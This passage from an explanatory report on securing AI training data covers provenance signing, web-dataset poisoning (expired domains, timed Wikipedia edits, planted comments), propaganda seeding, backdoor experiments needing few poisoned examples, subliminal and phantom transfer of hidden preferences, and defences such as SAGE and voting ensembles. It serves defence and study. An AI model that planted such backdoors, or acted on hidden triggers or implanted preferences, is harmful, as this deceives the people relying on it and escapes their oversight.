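The gate depends on the trainer's own account of the training. With ordinary software, a customer can sometimes rebuild a program from its source and check that the result is identical. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) argue in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that this does not work for trained models, because repeated runs do not produce the same weights bit for bit. A matching digest therefore cannot show that a model came from the process described in its attestation, so the customer has to trust whoever signed it.

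*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) moves some of that trust from the trainer to hardware. It runs training inside a trusted execution environment, an area of memory that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including its administrators. Software in that environment computes digests of everything that enters and leaves, records the operations performed, and signs the record with a key generated by the hardware. Each record includes the digests of the attestations for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a model back through fine-tuning to the original data.

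Atlas stores these records in a transparency log, a Merkle tree that operators can add entries to but cannot remove entries from undetected. Before a step begins, a verification service checks each input's signatures and compares its digest with a known good value in the log. It then checks the hardware's record of the processing and traces the input's history as far back as the verifier's policy requires. In an admission gate like the one Tan and colleagues propose, such a record would be better evidence than a trainer's signed statement.

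Spoczynski and colleagues built a prototype of Atlas that added less than 8% overhead to training in preliminary tests on two fine-tuning jobs. The models were small by current standards, the larger having about 2 billion weights, and the researchers note that support for extending these guarantees to graphics chips was still immature. Atlas assumes that the log and the verifiers are trustworthy, and it does not cover physical attacks on the hardware. Like the digests in a provenance statement, its records do not help if someone poisoned the tickets beforehand.

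Other researchers want evidence about training that does not depend on trusting the trainer. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a transcript of the training steps that verifiers can challenge, with digests that let them check any fragment of the data used. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which can prove a statement about data without revealing the data, to establish which batches the trainer used. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) found no efficient method in current practice for tying attestations about training data to the resulting model.

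### Four attacks

Suppose a contractor sends the company a file of rewritten replies, and someone changes it in transit. The signature check detects the change because the file's digest no longer matches the signed manifest, and the attacker cannot sign a new manifest as the contractor. An unsigned digest on the download page would be much weaker protection, because an attacker who controls the page can replace both the digest and the file. Stokes and colleagues observed in 2021 that public datasets seldom came with anything better than an unsigned digest.

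A dataset swapped for another with the same name is harder to catch, because a name alone is poor evidence of origin. Maruseac says that several Hugging Face accounts offer models called Llama, but only one belongs to Meta, the developer. Some of the others belong to security researchers who uploaded malicious versions to demonstrate the problem. An attacker can sign the substitute with their own key, so it will pass a check that accepts any valid signature. The check will catch the substitute if the company's policy names the signer it expects. Even then, the attacker could supply an old version that the expected signer did sign, perhaps one with poisoned records that the supplier has since removed. To prevent that, the company must also specify the version or digest it wants.

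Signing eliminates the risk of a distributor altering a model only for customers who verify the signature and know exactly what they are expecting. CoSAI's claim that signing means this risk is "completely eliminated" is therefore too broad. It does not apply to hosted models, because the customer never holds the weights.

Signature checks cannot detect a false statement signed by the supplier. If a supplier sells 2,000 support tickets as the work of trained finance staff when anonymous strangers wrote them, the digests will match and the signature will be genuine. SLSA's documentation acknowledges that the framework has no solution for malicious producers of closed-source software. The NSA guidance suggests requiring suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material, but a supplier that hasn't checked carefully can sign that in good faith. Hardware records like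 those in Atlas could expose a false claim about processing, such as a claim that a skipped filtering step was run, but not a false claim about who wrote the original tickets. The signature still has some value if the falsehood is discovered later, because the supplier cannot plausibly deny having made the claim.

Whether the check catches an insider depends on what the insider can sign. Gan and Ghodsi cite an intern who sabotaged models at ByteDance. Maruseac describes interns who tampered with a saved copy of a colleague's half-trained model, so that training resumed from the damaged version. Checking the digest before resuming would stop that kind of tampering, provided the saboteur could not sign the damaged copy. But if an authorised engineer adds the forty Larkfield tickets and signs the dataset, every check passes. Researchers have measured the same failure in experiments on retrieval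 stores.

To guard against an insider with signing rights, one person's signature should not be enough. SLSA's documentation gives the example of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, where a contractor with access to the code changed it to redirect funds to themselves. A required review by a second person could have caught the change. For the ticket dataset, the export platform could hold the signing key and sign only what the approved script produced, as in SLSA's Build Level 3. An engineer could then no longer add tickets between export and signing, but an administrator could still edit tickets in the helpdesk before the export.

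### Origin and truth

Signing proves where data came from but not whether it is true. According to the NSA guidance, C2PA's signed metadata alone does not show whether content is "true". Signing a false dinner limit does not correct it, and a company that treated "signed" as "safe" might be worse off than one that remained suspicious.

Someone has to examine data to judge whether it is true, and the result applies only to the version examined. If the finance team spends a week reading the tickets and someone replaces the files the following night, their review doesn't cover the new files. With a signed manifest, the company can confirm months later that it is training on the same files the team read. A reviewer can also sign a separate property claim, so that the gate can require evidence of review as well as origin.

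For the travel policy, the company could require signatures from both the editor and a second member of the finance team before version 14 enters the retrieval store. An attacker using the editor's stolen login would then also have to get the change in the dinner limit from €40 to €400 past a colleague, or take over a second account. The two signatures would not prove that €400 is the right limit.

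## Collecting data from the web and from suppliers

A signature helps when somebody prepared the data and can vouch for it. Most web pages have no such signer, and many web datasets do not contain the pages themselves. A large image dataset often lists only each image's web address and caption, and anyone training on it downloads the images from those addresses. Dataset compilers leave the images out because of storage costs, privacy and copyright.

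After the compiler of an image catalogue has looked at an image, whoever controls its web address can change what that address returns. Most changes are innocent, such as a site's owner resizing pictures. But owners also let domain names expire, and anyone can then buy the name and decide what every old address under it returns. Two companies that use the same catalogue a year apart may therefore train on different images.

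### Expired domains and timed edits

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes split-view poisoning, in which an attacker buys expired domains that appear in a catalogue and puts altered images at the old addresses. It estimates that, at 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of about 40,000 images, or 0.01% of the roughly 400 million in the LAION-400M catalogue. An attacker needs far fewer. The researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy and trained a model on it, and the model misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time. In a second test, the attack got a safety filter to flag a chosen picture as unsuitable more than 90% of the time.

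People were still downloading these datasets years after their release. The researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets, set them to return only error messages, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. Older datasets were more exposed, but new ones were also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release, $1,000 would already have bought the domains behind 0.1% of its images.

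In their other attack, frontrunning, the attacker needs to control a page for only a few minutes. Volunteers usually undo vandalism on Wikipedia quickly, but developers train on periodic copies of the encyclopedia, called snapshots. The English snapshots started on the 1st and 20th of each month and copied articles in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when an article would be copied. A malicious edit made just before then stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer soon removes it from the live page.

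The researchers, who made no edits themselves, used 18 months of edits and reversals to estimate that an attacker could get bad edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. For the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. An attacker is unlikely to reach these figures in practice because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive addresses.

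They also looked for signs that someone had already used the expired-domain attack, and found none. The one domain that fitted the pattern belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements on it.

### Digests, delays and comparisons

To stop split-view poisoning, the compiler can record a digest of each image when cataloguing it, and the downloader can discard any image whose digest differs. This catches any alteration, but it also discards a lot of harmless data. Carlini and colleagues tested it on CC3M, a 2018 catalogue of 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original digests, so a strict check would have left a third of the dataset. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes to an image, would keep more of the harmless images, but attackers can craft a poisoned image that passes. A company can avoid the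 problem by keeping its own copy of the images it first reviewed, if it can afford the storage and has the right to keep them.

Dataset maintainers responded. By the paper's 2024 revision, six of the datasets came with SHA-256 digests of their images, and the most popular download tool had an option to check them. But three large datasets released after the paper first appeared, including Falcon RefinedWeb, had no digests. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the snapshot problem, though Carlini and colleagues report no change to the procedure. The NSA guidance of May 2025 still listed Wikipedia as vulnerable.

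Digests do not help against a timed edit, because the snapshot already contains the edit when anyone first computes its digest. Wikipedia could instead copy articles in random order. If copying takes 24 hours and a bad edit lasts 2.5 hours on average, an attacker who cannot predict when an article will be copied has about a 10% chance of getting an edit into the snapshot. Wikipedia could also delay releasing each snapshot and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. Both methods depend on an editor noticing the bad edit, so a subtle falsehood on a page that few people read could survive either.

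General web crawls are harder to protect, because no one has reviewed an original version of each page and pages change all the time. An attacker does not even have to own a page to add text to it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would end up in training data. They worked on stored pages and posted nothing on real sites. Of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, 3.4% had comments. When the researchers swapped their own text in, 71.9% of the comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters that the makers of a large open training set had used. The chance for a page picked at random is therefore

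0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to plant 250 poisoned documents, which may be enough for a backdoor. Most of those attempts would fail because the page takes no comments. An attacker who skipped such pages would need only about 6,300 comments, if every site published them and the crawler came back to collect them.

Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion weights on text that included planted praise for one brand over a rival. When the praise made up 0.1% of the training text, the largest model favoured the promoted brand in 71.5% of tests, against 52.5% for a clean model. Fine-tuning on clean data shrank the gap to less than three percentage points. Training on clean data may remove planted opinions more easily than backdoors like the one Hu and colleagues built, which survived it.

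As one remedy, Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies of the same page from successive crawls and treating newly added comments as riskier, but they did not test this. A comparison would show a developer which text is new, but most new comments are harmless, so the developer would need another way to decide which to drop.

| Problem | Defence | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Content at a listed address changes after cataloguing | Digest recorded at cataloguing | Anything already bad when the compiler recorded it |
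| Someone edits a page just before a snapshot | Random copying order, or a delay before release | Edits that no editor notices |
| Strangers add text to an existing page | Comparison of snapshots over time | Poison that resembles ordinary new comments |
| A site publishes false material from its first day | Choice of sources | False material that reputable sites repeat |

### Who is seeding the web

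The Pravda network is the best-documented case of sites that were bad from the start. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes about 150 websites that only republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, put the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Nukta. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project suspect that the articles are meant for AI models. They call this practice "LLM grooming" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

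Some of this material has reached the archives that developers train on. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from DFRLab, a research lab at the Atlantic Council, found 37 pages from the network's English-language site in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 one year later. That is still a tiny share of the roughly 2 billion pages in each monthly crawl.

It is not known whether those pages have changed any model. DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, by giving it the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it produced the rest. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda pages existed, so the test could not cover them. The model did reproduce, almost word for word, an article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. It reproduced nothing from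 a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. Common Crawl did not capture the text of most articles from Glassbridge, a Chinese network, because the network's pages load their text with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's software does not run.

DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised" and that the Pravda pages will almost certainly skew future models. The RT result supports the first claim, in the sense that propaganda got into a model's training text. It does not show that the model would present the article's claims as true when asked about them, and the Doppelgänger result suggests that an archived page may have no effect.

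Tests of chatbots' answers have produced different results. NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims 33.55% of the time, according to Techdirt's *Automated 'Pravda' Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives Surreptitiously*. A peer-reviewed study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, repeatedly asked four chatbots 13 questions in April 2025. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, nearly always in reply to narrow questions that reputable outlets had not covered. The researchers also criticised NewsGuard for using obscure prompts and for including in its count some answers that had flagged the claims as disinformation. Thirteen questions are too few to settle the matter, but the pattern of citations fits the researchers' explanation that chatbots fall back on poor sources where good ones are missing.

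Neither study isolates the effect of training, because a chatbot that searches the web can repeat a page its model never trained on. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes a journalist who invented a hot-dog-eating championship on a personal website and found chatbots repeating it within 24 hours. Despite the post's title, the chatbots almost certainly found the claim through live search, since 24 hours is far too short for training. A company can block a site from search results in minutes, but that does not change a model already trained on the site's pages.

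Opponents of AI have also begun trying to poison training data. Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in early January 2026, asks website owners to add links that lead AI companies' crawlers to corrupted data, according to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*. Futurism relays a source's claim that the campaign's members work for major American AI companies. Neither outlet reports a measured effect on any model. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that large developers filter their data too thoroughly to be poisoned easily, and that specialised systems with narrower datasets and fewer checks are more exposed. That seems right for a company that collects its own pages on a single subject, because a few hundred bad pages could make up a large share of its data.

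### What the security agencies ask for

The NSA guidance divides the work between those who compile datasets and those who use them. Compilers should publish a digest for every raw item, periodically download the items again, and remove or review any that have changed. They should also certify, as far as they can, that the dataset contained nothing malicious or inaccurate when they published it. Users should check the digests, examine the data before admitting it, sign it on arrival and keep it in a database that records every change as a new entry. If that database fails its certificate check before a training run, users should abort the run and audit the data.

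For crawled data, the agencies recommend relying on consensus, such as trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. The Pravda network could defeat this check, because 150 sites carrying the same article would look like strong agreement. A company would have to count independent publishers instead of web addresses. Even that might not be enough, since DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia articles that cite Pravda sites. The agencies advise organisations that cannot check crawled data properly not to use it for now.

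Later guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) deals more directly with suppliers. Agencies from seven other countries, including the US, UK and Japan, co-signed an updated version in March 2026. The updated version tells organisations to hold outside data on isolated systems and test it before moving it inside. MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026) lists this advice among the main additions. The guidance also tells organisations to make sure suppliers report security incidents when they discover them, and to put security requirements into contracts.

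### Terms for a supply contract

Neither document contains contract wording. Suppose the company behind the expenses assistant wants to buy 2,000 support tickets to add to its own. The terms below would put the agencies' advice into practice. The time limits are illustrative.

| Term | What the supplier agrees to | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Signed deliveries | Deliver the data itself, never a list of addresses, with a manifest signed by a named key. Give the address, collection time and digest of anything taken from the web | Changes after collection or in transit |
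| Notice of changes | Give 30 days' notice of any new source, subcontractor or processing step. List every record added, removed or altered since the last delivery. Let the company stay on the old version | A bad batch that arrives as a routine update |
| Right to inspect sources | Show the original of any record the company picks, with its author and editors, including records from subcontractors | False claims about who wrote the data |
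| Incident reports | Report any suspected tampering within 72 hours and identify the affected records | Continued training on data the supplier already distrusts |

The right to inspect helps most against a dishonest supplier, because such a supplier can still sign every delivery and give notice of every change. If strangers wrote 200 of the 2,000 tickets, tracing 30 at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of theirs. With 40 planted tickets, the chance falls to about 46%. In either case, the inspector would still have to recognise the ticket as suspect.

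If a supplier offers only a certificate that its data is clean, the contract should also require it to describe the checks behind the certificate and provide their results. The NSA guidance similarly recommends that suppliers provide evidence that their filtering works, ideally test results.

The contract should also describe each attack in plain words, because even specialists use the names differently. A client summary by the law firm Alston & Bird, *NSA, CISA, FBI, and International Partners Issue Joint Guidance* (2025), describes split-view poisoning as tampering with selected subsets of the data. A supplier who relied on that definition could argue that the contract did not cover a changed web page.

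A company can realistically get these terms from a supplier of 2,000 tickets, which needs the sale. The developer of a large base model is unlikely to let one customer inspect its training data, and a company that downloads free weights usually has no supply contract to negotiate. The agencies advise caution with any model whose developer gives no assurances about its data. In practice, the company then has to rely on its own tests.

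## Choosing and screening fine-tuning data

A company chooses every example it fine-tunes on, so it can reject a source or review individual examples and leave some out. How strictly it needs to screen them depends on how few poisoned examples an attacker needs. Researchers long assumed that this number grows with the size of the training set, which would make large datasets safer.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

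*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, an October 2025 study by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested that assumption. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the training sets ranged from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

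The backdoor made a model write gibberish when its input contained a trigger word. Each poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. To test a model, the researchers added the trigger to 300 ordinary excerpts and measured the perplexity of what the model wrote next. Perplexity is higher when text is harder to predict, and a rise of 50 meant the writing was visibly damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

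In a separate set of experiments, closer to what a company does, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests, and mixed in poisoned examples that taught it to comply when a trigger was present. Even when they raised the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the attack's success depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. They got the same result when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service. Without the trigger, the poisoned Llama models kept refusing harmful requests and did about as well on standard tests as models fine-tuned on clean data.

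The behaviours were simple and the models small by current standards. Anthropic's summary leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or harder behaviours, such as writing flawed code. The models trained from scratch also never went through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

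Later work supports the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but the number needed varies widely. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that a company trains while leaving the original model unchanged. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, 23 poisoned examples made the attack succeed more than 90% of the time. On a model with 7 billion, 15 or fewer were enough. In *SilentCall* (2026), Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues needed many more to teach an agent to add a hidden tool call to its normal work. In 161 fine-tuning runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, whatever their share of the data, and it became common from about 1,000.

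The runs by Pallakonda and colleagues also show that a company cannot judge its data by how smoothly training goes. Four runs on the same data mix, differing only in their random starting point, ended with almost the same training error, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

The agent backdoor built by Hu and colleagues was harder still to plant with a small amount of poisoned data. With 2,500 poisoned documents and a rare trigger that the attacker must place where the agent will read it, their largest agent issued the malicious command on only 1.4% of test requests, even with 32 tries at each. With 200 times as much poison, it did so on 20%. They kept the training set the same size throughout, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the training set.

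### Why a percentage limit gives little protection

Suppose a company lets no source supply more than a share *s* of its *n* training examples. One source can then supply *s* × *n* of them. If a backdoor takes *m* poisoned examples, the limit stops a single hostile source only when

s < m / n

If a backdoor takes 23 examples, the limit for the 6,212 support tickets would have to be below 0.37%. A 1% limit would allow 62 tickets, more than the 40 used in the "Larkfield offsite" attack. If the company later collects 62,000 tickets, a 1% limit would allow 620, while the attacker would still need 23.

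The gap is much wider in pretraining. A 0.1% limit on 260 billion tokens allows 260 million, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the October 2025 study. That is roughly 600 times as many as the attack needed.

A limit stated as a number of examples stays the same as the dataset grows. The right number for a particular model and behaviour is unknown, because results range from 15 to about 1,000, so a company should set the limit as low as its data allows.

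### From the helpdesk to the training set

The company must first decide which sources to accept. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* points out that an attacker can add malicious data to a system trained on user data just by creating an account. The expenses helpdesk is a little better protected, because only employees can use its form. But 732 of the tickets came from forwarded emails, which anybody could have written. The company could approve the 5,480 form tickets and hold the emails back until someone has read them. If it left the emails out permanently, it might lose its only tickets in which a hotel disputes a bill.

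The next control is a limit on how many tickets each contributor can supply. If the company takes at most five from any one employee, an attacker needs eight accounts to plant forty. The same limit does not work for the people who write the replies. If the 14 finance staff who can edit tickets wrote them all, each wrote about 440, and contractors then rewrote 900 of the total. The replies are also the more dangerous half of a ticket, because they teach the model what to approve. A narrower limit would suit them better, such as including at most five of each person's approvals without a receipt.

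Removing duplicates stops an attacker from getting the effect of forty tickets by pasting one ticket forty times. Comparing digests finds exact copies, and comparing runs of words finds near copies. An attacker can avoid both checks by using a language model to vary the wording. Hu and colleagues had a model write their most effective poison on 10,000 topics in 50 styles, so the documents shared a rule but little of their wording. The company should keep a list of what it removes, because forty nearly identical tickets from different accounts are a good reason to investigate.

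A second person then reviews what is left. People are poor at spotting poison in images. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisoned images whose labels were correct. Tickets should be easier, because the reviewer can check each reply against the policy in force on that date. Checking whether the policy allowed the reply without a receipt should catch a Larkfield ticket that a reviewer looking only for something odd might pass.

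If the reviewer reads a random tenth of the tickets, the sample has about a 98% chance of including at least one of the forty poisoned ones. If the reviewer recognises only 14% of the poisoned tickets they read, as the annotators did with images, the chance of catching at least one falls to about 43%. The company would do better to have the reviewer read every reply that makes an exception to the policy.

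Finally, to keep out later changes, the company freezes the reviewed tickets as a numbered version, signs the manifest and trains only on those files. To correct a ticket, the company issues a new numbered version, and the second person reads only the changes.

### Training with and without each source

Provenance records can help find poisoned data before a model goes into service, as well as help investigators after an attack. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017) use them to screen data in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*. They reason that an attacker usually controls only some accounts or devices, so poisoned examples cluster by source.

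The company groups the data by one item in the provenance record, such as the account that wrote the reply. For each group, it trains one model on all the data and another on everything except that group. It then tests both on examples it trusts. If the model trained without the group does better, the company removes the group.

A company without any trusted examples can split its own data at random into a training half and a test half. To check whether a group of data is poisoned, it must remove that group from both halves, because poison left in the test half would distort the measured accuracy. Baracaldo and colleagues show this with 200 clean data points and 30 poisoned ones. Removing the poison from only the training half lowered measured accuracy from 82% to 78%, which made the poison look useful. Removing it from both halves raised measured accuracy to 93%.

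Testing examples in groups makes the harm easier to detect than testing them one at a time, and it takes far fewer training runs. In simulations with data from many devices, group testing outperformed an earlier method that tests examples individually. Those simulations used small classifiers, and every compromised device sent only poisoned data. An attacker who mixed forty bad replies with four hundred good ones would be harder to catch.

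The method is also designed to find attacks that make a model worse overall. The Larkfield backdoor leaves ordinary claims unaffected, so the comparison would not flag the account responsible. For each person who wrote replies, the company could instead train a model without that person's replies, give it the questions they answered, and read the cases where the model's answers differ from theirs. A model trained without the Larkfield replies would probably ask for a receipt. This variation does not require knowing the trigger, but it is untested. It would take one training run for each of the 15 or so reply accounts, and would be impractical for a thousand employee accounts.

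### Outliers and verified examples

Outlier detection looks for examples that differ from the rest, on the assumption that poison is unusual. One common method, activation clustering, records a model's internal activity on each example, splits the examples of each class into two clusters and flags the smaller one. But poison can look ordinary, and legitimate data contains rare cases, such as an employee claiming travel costs for a guide dog. A filter may remove the tickets that would have taught the model to handle such cases. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) reports a similar conflict, in which methods meant to help models learn from under-represented groups could not reliably distinguish legitimate examples from poison.

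Han and colleagues measured how much clean data such filters can discard. They poisoned 500 of the 50,000 small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset. EPIC, which drops isolated examples during training, removed about 20,000 images when tested against one attack, but fewer than 100 of those were poisoned. Activation clustering hardly reduced the success of three of the four backdoor attacks they tried.

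Their own method, SAGE, starts from a few examples that an expert has confirmed as clean or poisoned. A separate neural network turns every image into a list of numbers, much like an embedding. For each unchecked image *i*, SAGE then computes a weighted average over the verified images *j*:

pᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ gⱼ / Σⱼ wᵢⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = exp(τ × similarity of i and j)

Here gⱼ is 1 for a confirmed poison and 0 for a confirmed clean image, and τ sets how strongly the closest matches count. SAGE removes the image if pᵢ is at least 0.5.

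Using 22 verified images, two of them poisoned, SAGE found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images, with a false-positive rate of at most about 1%. The success rates of the two strongest attacks without a trigger fell from 75–100% to at most 5%. SAGE was less effective against backdoors, whose success rates fell from about 90% to 13–46%. On a larger image set, it found only half of the poisoned images.

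The company needs at least a couple of confirmed poisons before it can use SAGE, so the method is better suited to cleaning up than to preventing a first attack. If investigators found two of the poisoned Larkfield tickets, they could use them to look for the other 38. Han and colleagues tested only images, and they acknowledge that an attacker could make each poisoned example different from the others. They also assume that the verified examples are correctly marked. One older method relies on 100 supposedly clean images, and a single poisoned image among them made its results worse than chance.

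### Voting among separately trained models

Filters give no guarantee about the poisoned examples they miss. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) provides a guarantee by limiting the effect of any single example. A hash function assigns each training example to one of *k* parts based only on the example's content. The company trains a separate model on each part, and the *k* models vote on every decision. An added example goes into only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

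For a decision with two outcomes, let n₁ be the votes for the winner and n₂ the votes for the loser. The outcome is certain to stay the same if an attacker adds or removes up to *r* examples, where

r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

The brackets mean rounding down, and t is 1 if the loser would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The formula divides by two because each changed vote takes one from the winner and gives one to the loser. Suppose 50 models vote on a claim, 38 refuse it and 12 approve it, and a tie counts as a refusal. Then r is 13, so an attacker would need at least 14 planted tickets to get the claim approved. Editing an existing ticket counts as two changes, one removal and one addition.

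According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. It means only that poison did not change the answer, which may still be wrong.

Strong guarantees need many models, which leaves each model with little training data. To withstand forty planted tickets, the winning answer must lead by 80 votes. With 80 models, all the models would have to agree, and each would train on about 78 tickets. Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half their test answers against more than 500 added images on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, which is harder. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves on this by using each example to train several models.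 *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, voting methods built on the most data-efficient learners are already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, so much larger gains may be impossible.

For large language models, training fifty adapters, each on a fiftieth of the tickets, takes about as much computation as training one adapter on all of them, but every claim then needs fifty answers instead of one. The models can vote on "approve" or "refuse", but not easily on a paragraph of advice. All fifty would also share one base model, so a backdoor in it could change all fifty votes at once. Training fifty base models on separate parts of the web would avoid that, but each would have far less text to learn from.

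The expenses company could get more protection from voting by assigning tickets to models according to who wrote the reply. One contractor could then change only one vote, however many replies they wrote. With 15 reply accounts and 15 models, no seven accounts could overturn a unanimous decision.

### Poison that nobody can see

Every screening method so far needs a poisoned example to differ from a clean one in some way that a person or a program can detect. In 2025, researchers described a case where the difference seems invisible, and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, to love cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers, then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining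 lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student is then more likely to answer "cat". Violent tendencies can pass between models in a similar way, according to *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, Hughes's Live Science report on the original study, which Nature published in 2026.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. In the open models they tested, it appeared only with adapters of certain sizes and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the standing instructions at the start of each conversation. In one test, 50.4% of answers mentioned wolves when those instructions matched the ones used in training, compared with 12.9% with no instructions and 8.9% before fine-tuning.

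That should reassure a company less than the paper's title suggests. The effect was strongest when models were fine-tuned with adapters and given the same standing instructions in training and in service. Adapters are a common way to fine-tune, and a company has good reason to keep the instructions the same. The original researchers also found the effect reliably in OpenAI models, whose fine-tuning method is not public. But it nearly vanished when the teacher and student were different models, so an attacker would have to know which model the company uses.

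Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) removed that obstacle in *Phantom Transfer*. They told a teacher model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, while giving short answers to general questions. They then deleted every answer in which a list of about 100 word patterns or a second model detected the target. The remaining answers, such as a temperature conversion, looked like training data for brevity. Student models from other families still picked up the preference when trained on them.

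The researchers then tried 11 ways to clean the data, and none stopped the attack consistently. In one, a model given a full description of the attack removed suspicious examples. In another, a model reworded every answer. After training on the pro-Reagan data, GPT-4.1 named Reagan as its favourite 80% of the time when a tenth of the examples had been removed at random, 64% when the model told about the attack had filtered them, and 60% when the answers had been reworded. The main filters flagged at most 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same share as for clean ones. The same kinds of filter caught every example in a standard backdoor dataset with an odd trigger word, so they are still worth running against cruder attacks.

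These results are weaker evidence against provenance checks than against filters. In the main experiments, one hostile teacher wrote every answer in the dataset, so a company that knew this could reject the whole dataset without having to detect any suspicious text. Unlike the backdoors in the October 2025 study, the attack also depended on the share of poisoned data. 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. Limiting the percentage of data from each source therefore helps against this attack, and a company should limit the number of examples from each source as well.

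Draganov and colleagues planted preferences in models, including some that appeared only after a trigger, but they did not try to change how a model handles a task like paying claims. Open-ended questions transferred the preferences much better than narrower ones, which suggests that replies about receipts would transfer them less well. The researchers saw nothing wrong in the examples, though they did not test whether trained reviewers would.

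The 900 replies that contractors rewrote are the main concern in the ticket dataset. If the contractors used a language model, it wrote 14% of the training set, and a finance reviewer who checks those replies against the policy might still find every one correct. The company can require contractors to name the model and share the instructions they gave it. It can also treat the 900 replies as a single source, fine-tune one model with them and one without, and compare the two models' answers to the same open-ended questions.

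## Running, testing and releasing a fine-tuned model

No screening method catches every poisoned example, so some may reach the training run. The company can still choose the starting model, control how the run works, and test the fine-tuned model before letting it approve claims.

### One training job

Suppose an engineer wants to fine-tune the expenses assistant on version 2.3.0 of the ticket dataset. The engineer files a request, and the manager responsible for the assistant approves it. An automated pipeline then runs the job under its own account, so the engineer never needs permission to write to the folder of finished models.

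The request lists a digest for every input: the dataset, base model, training script, software libraries and tokenizer. A label such as "latest version" is not enough, because it may refer to a different file by the time the job starts. The job stops if any digest doesn't match.

The job can read those inputs and write to one output folder, but it has no internet connection. Training scripts often download a library or dataset partway through, which would let in files that nobody approved, so the company keeps internal copies. Without a connection, any malicious code in the base model also can't send data out or take commands from its author.

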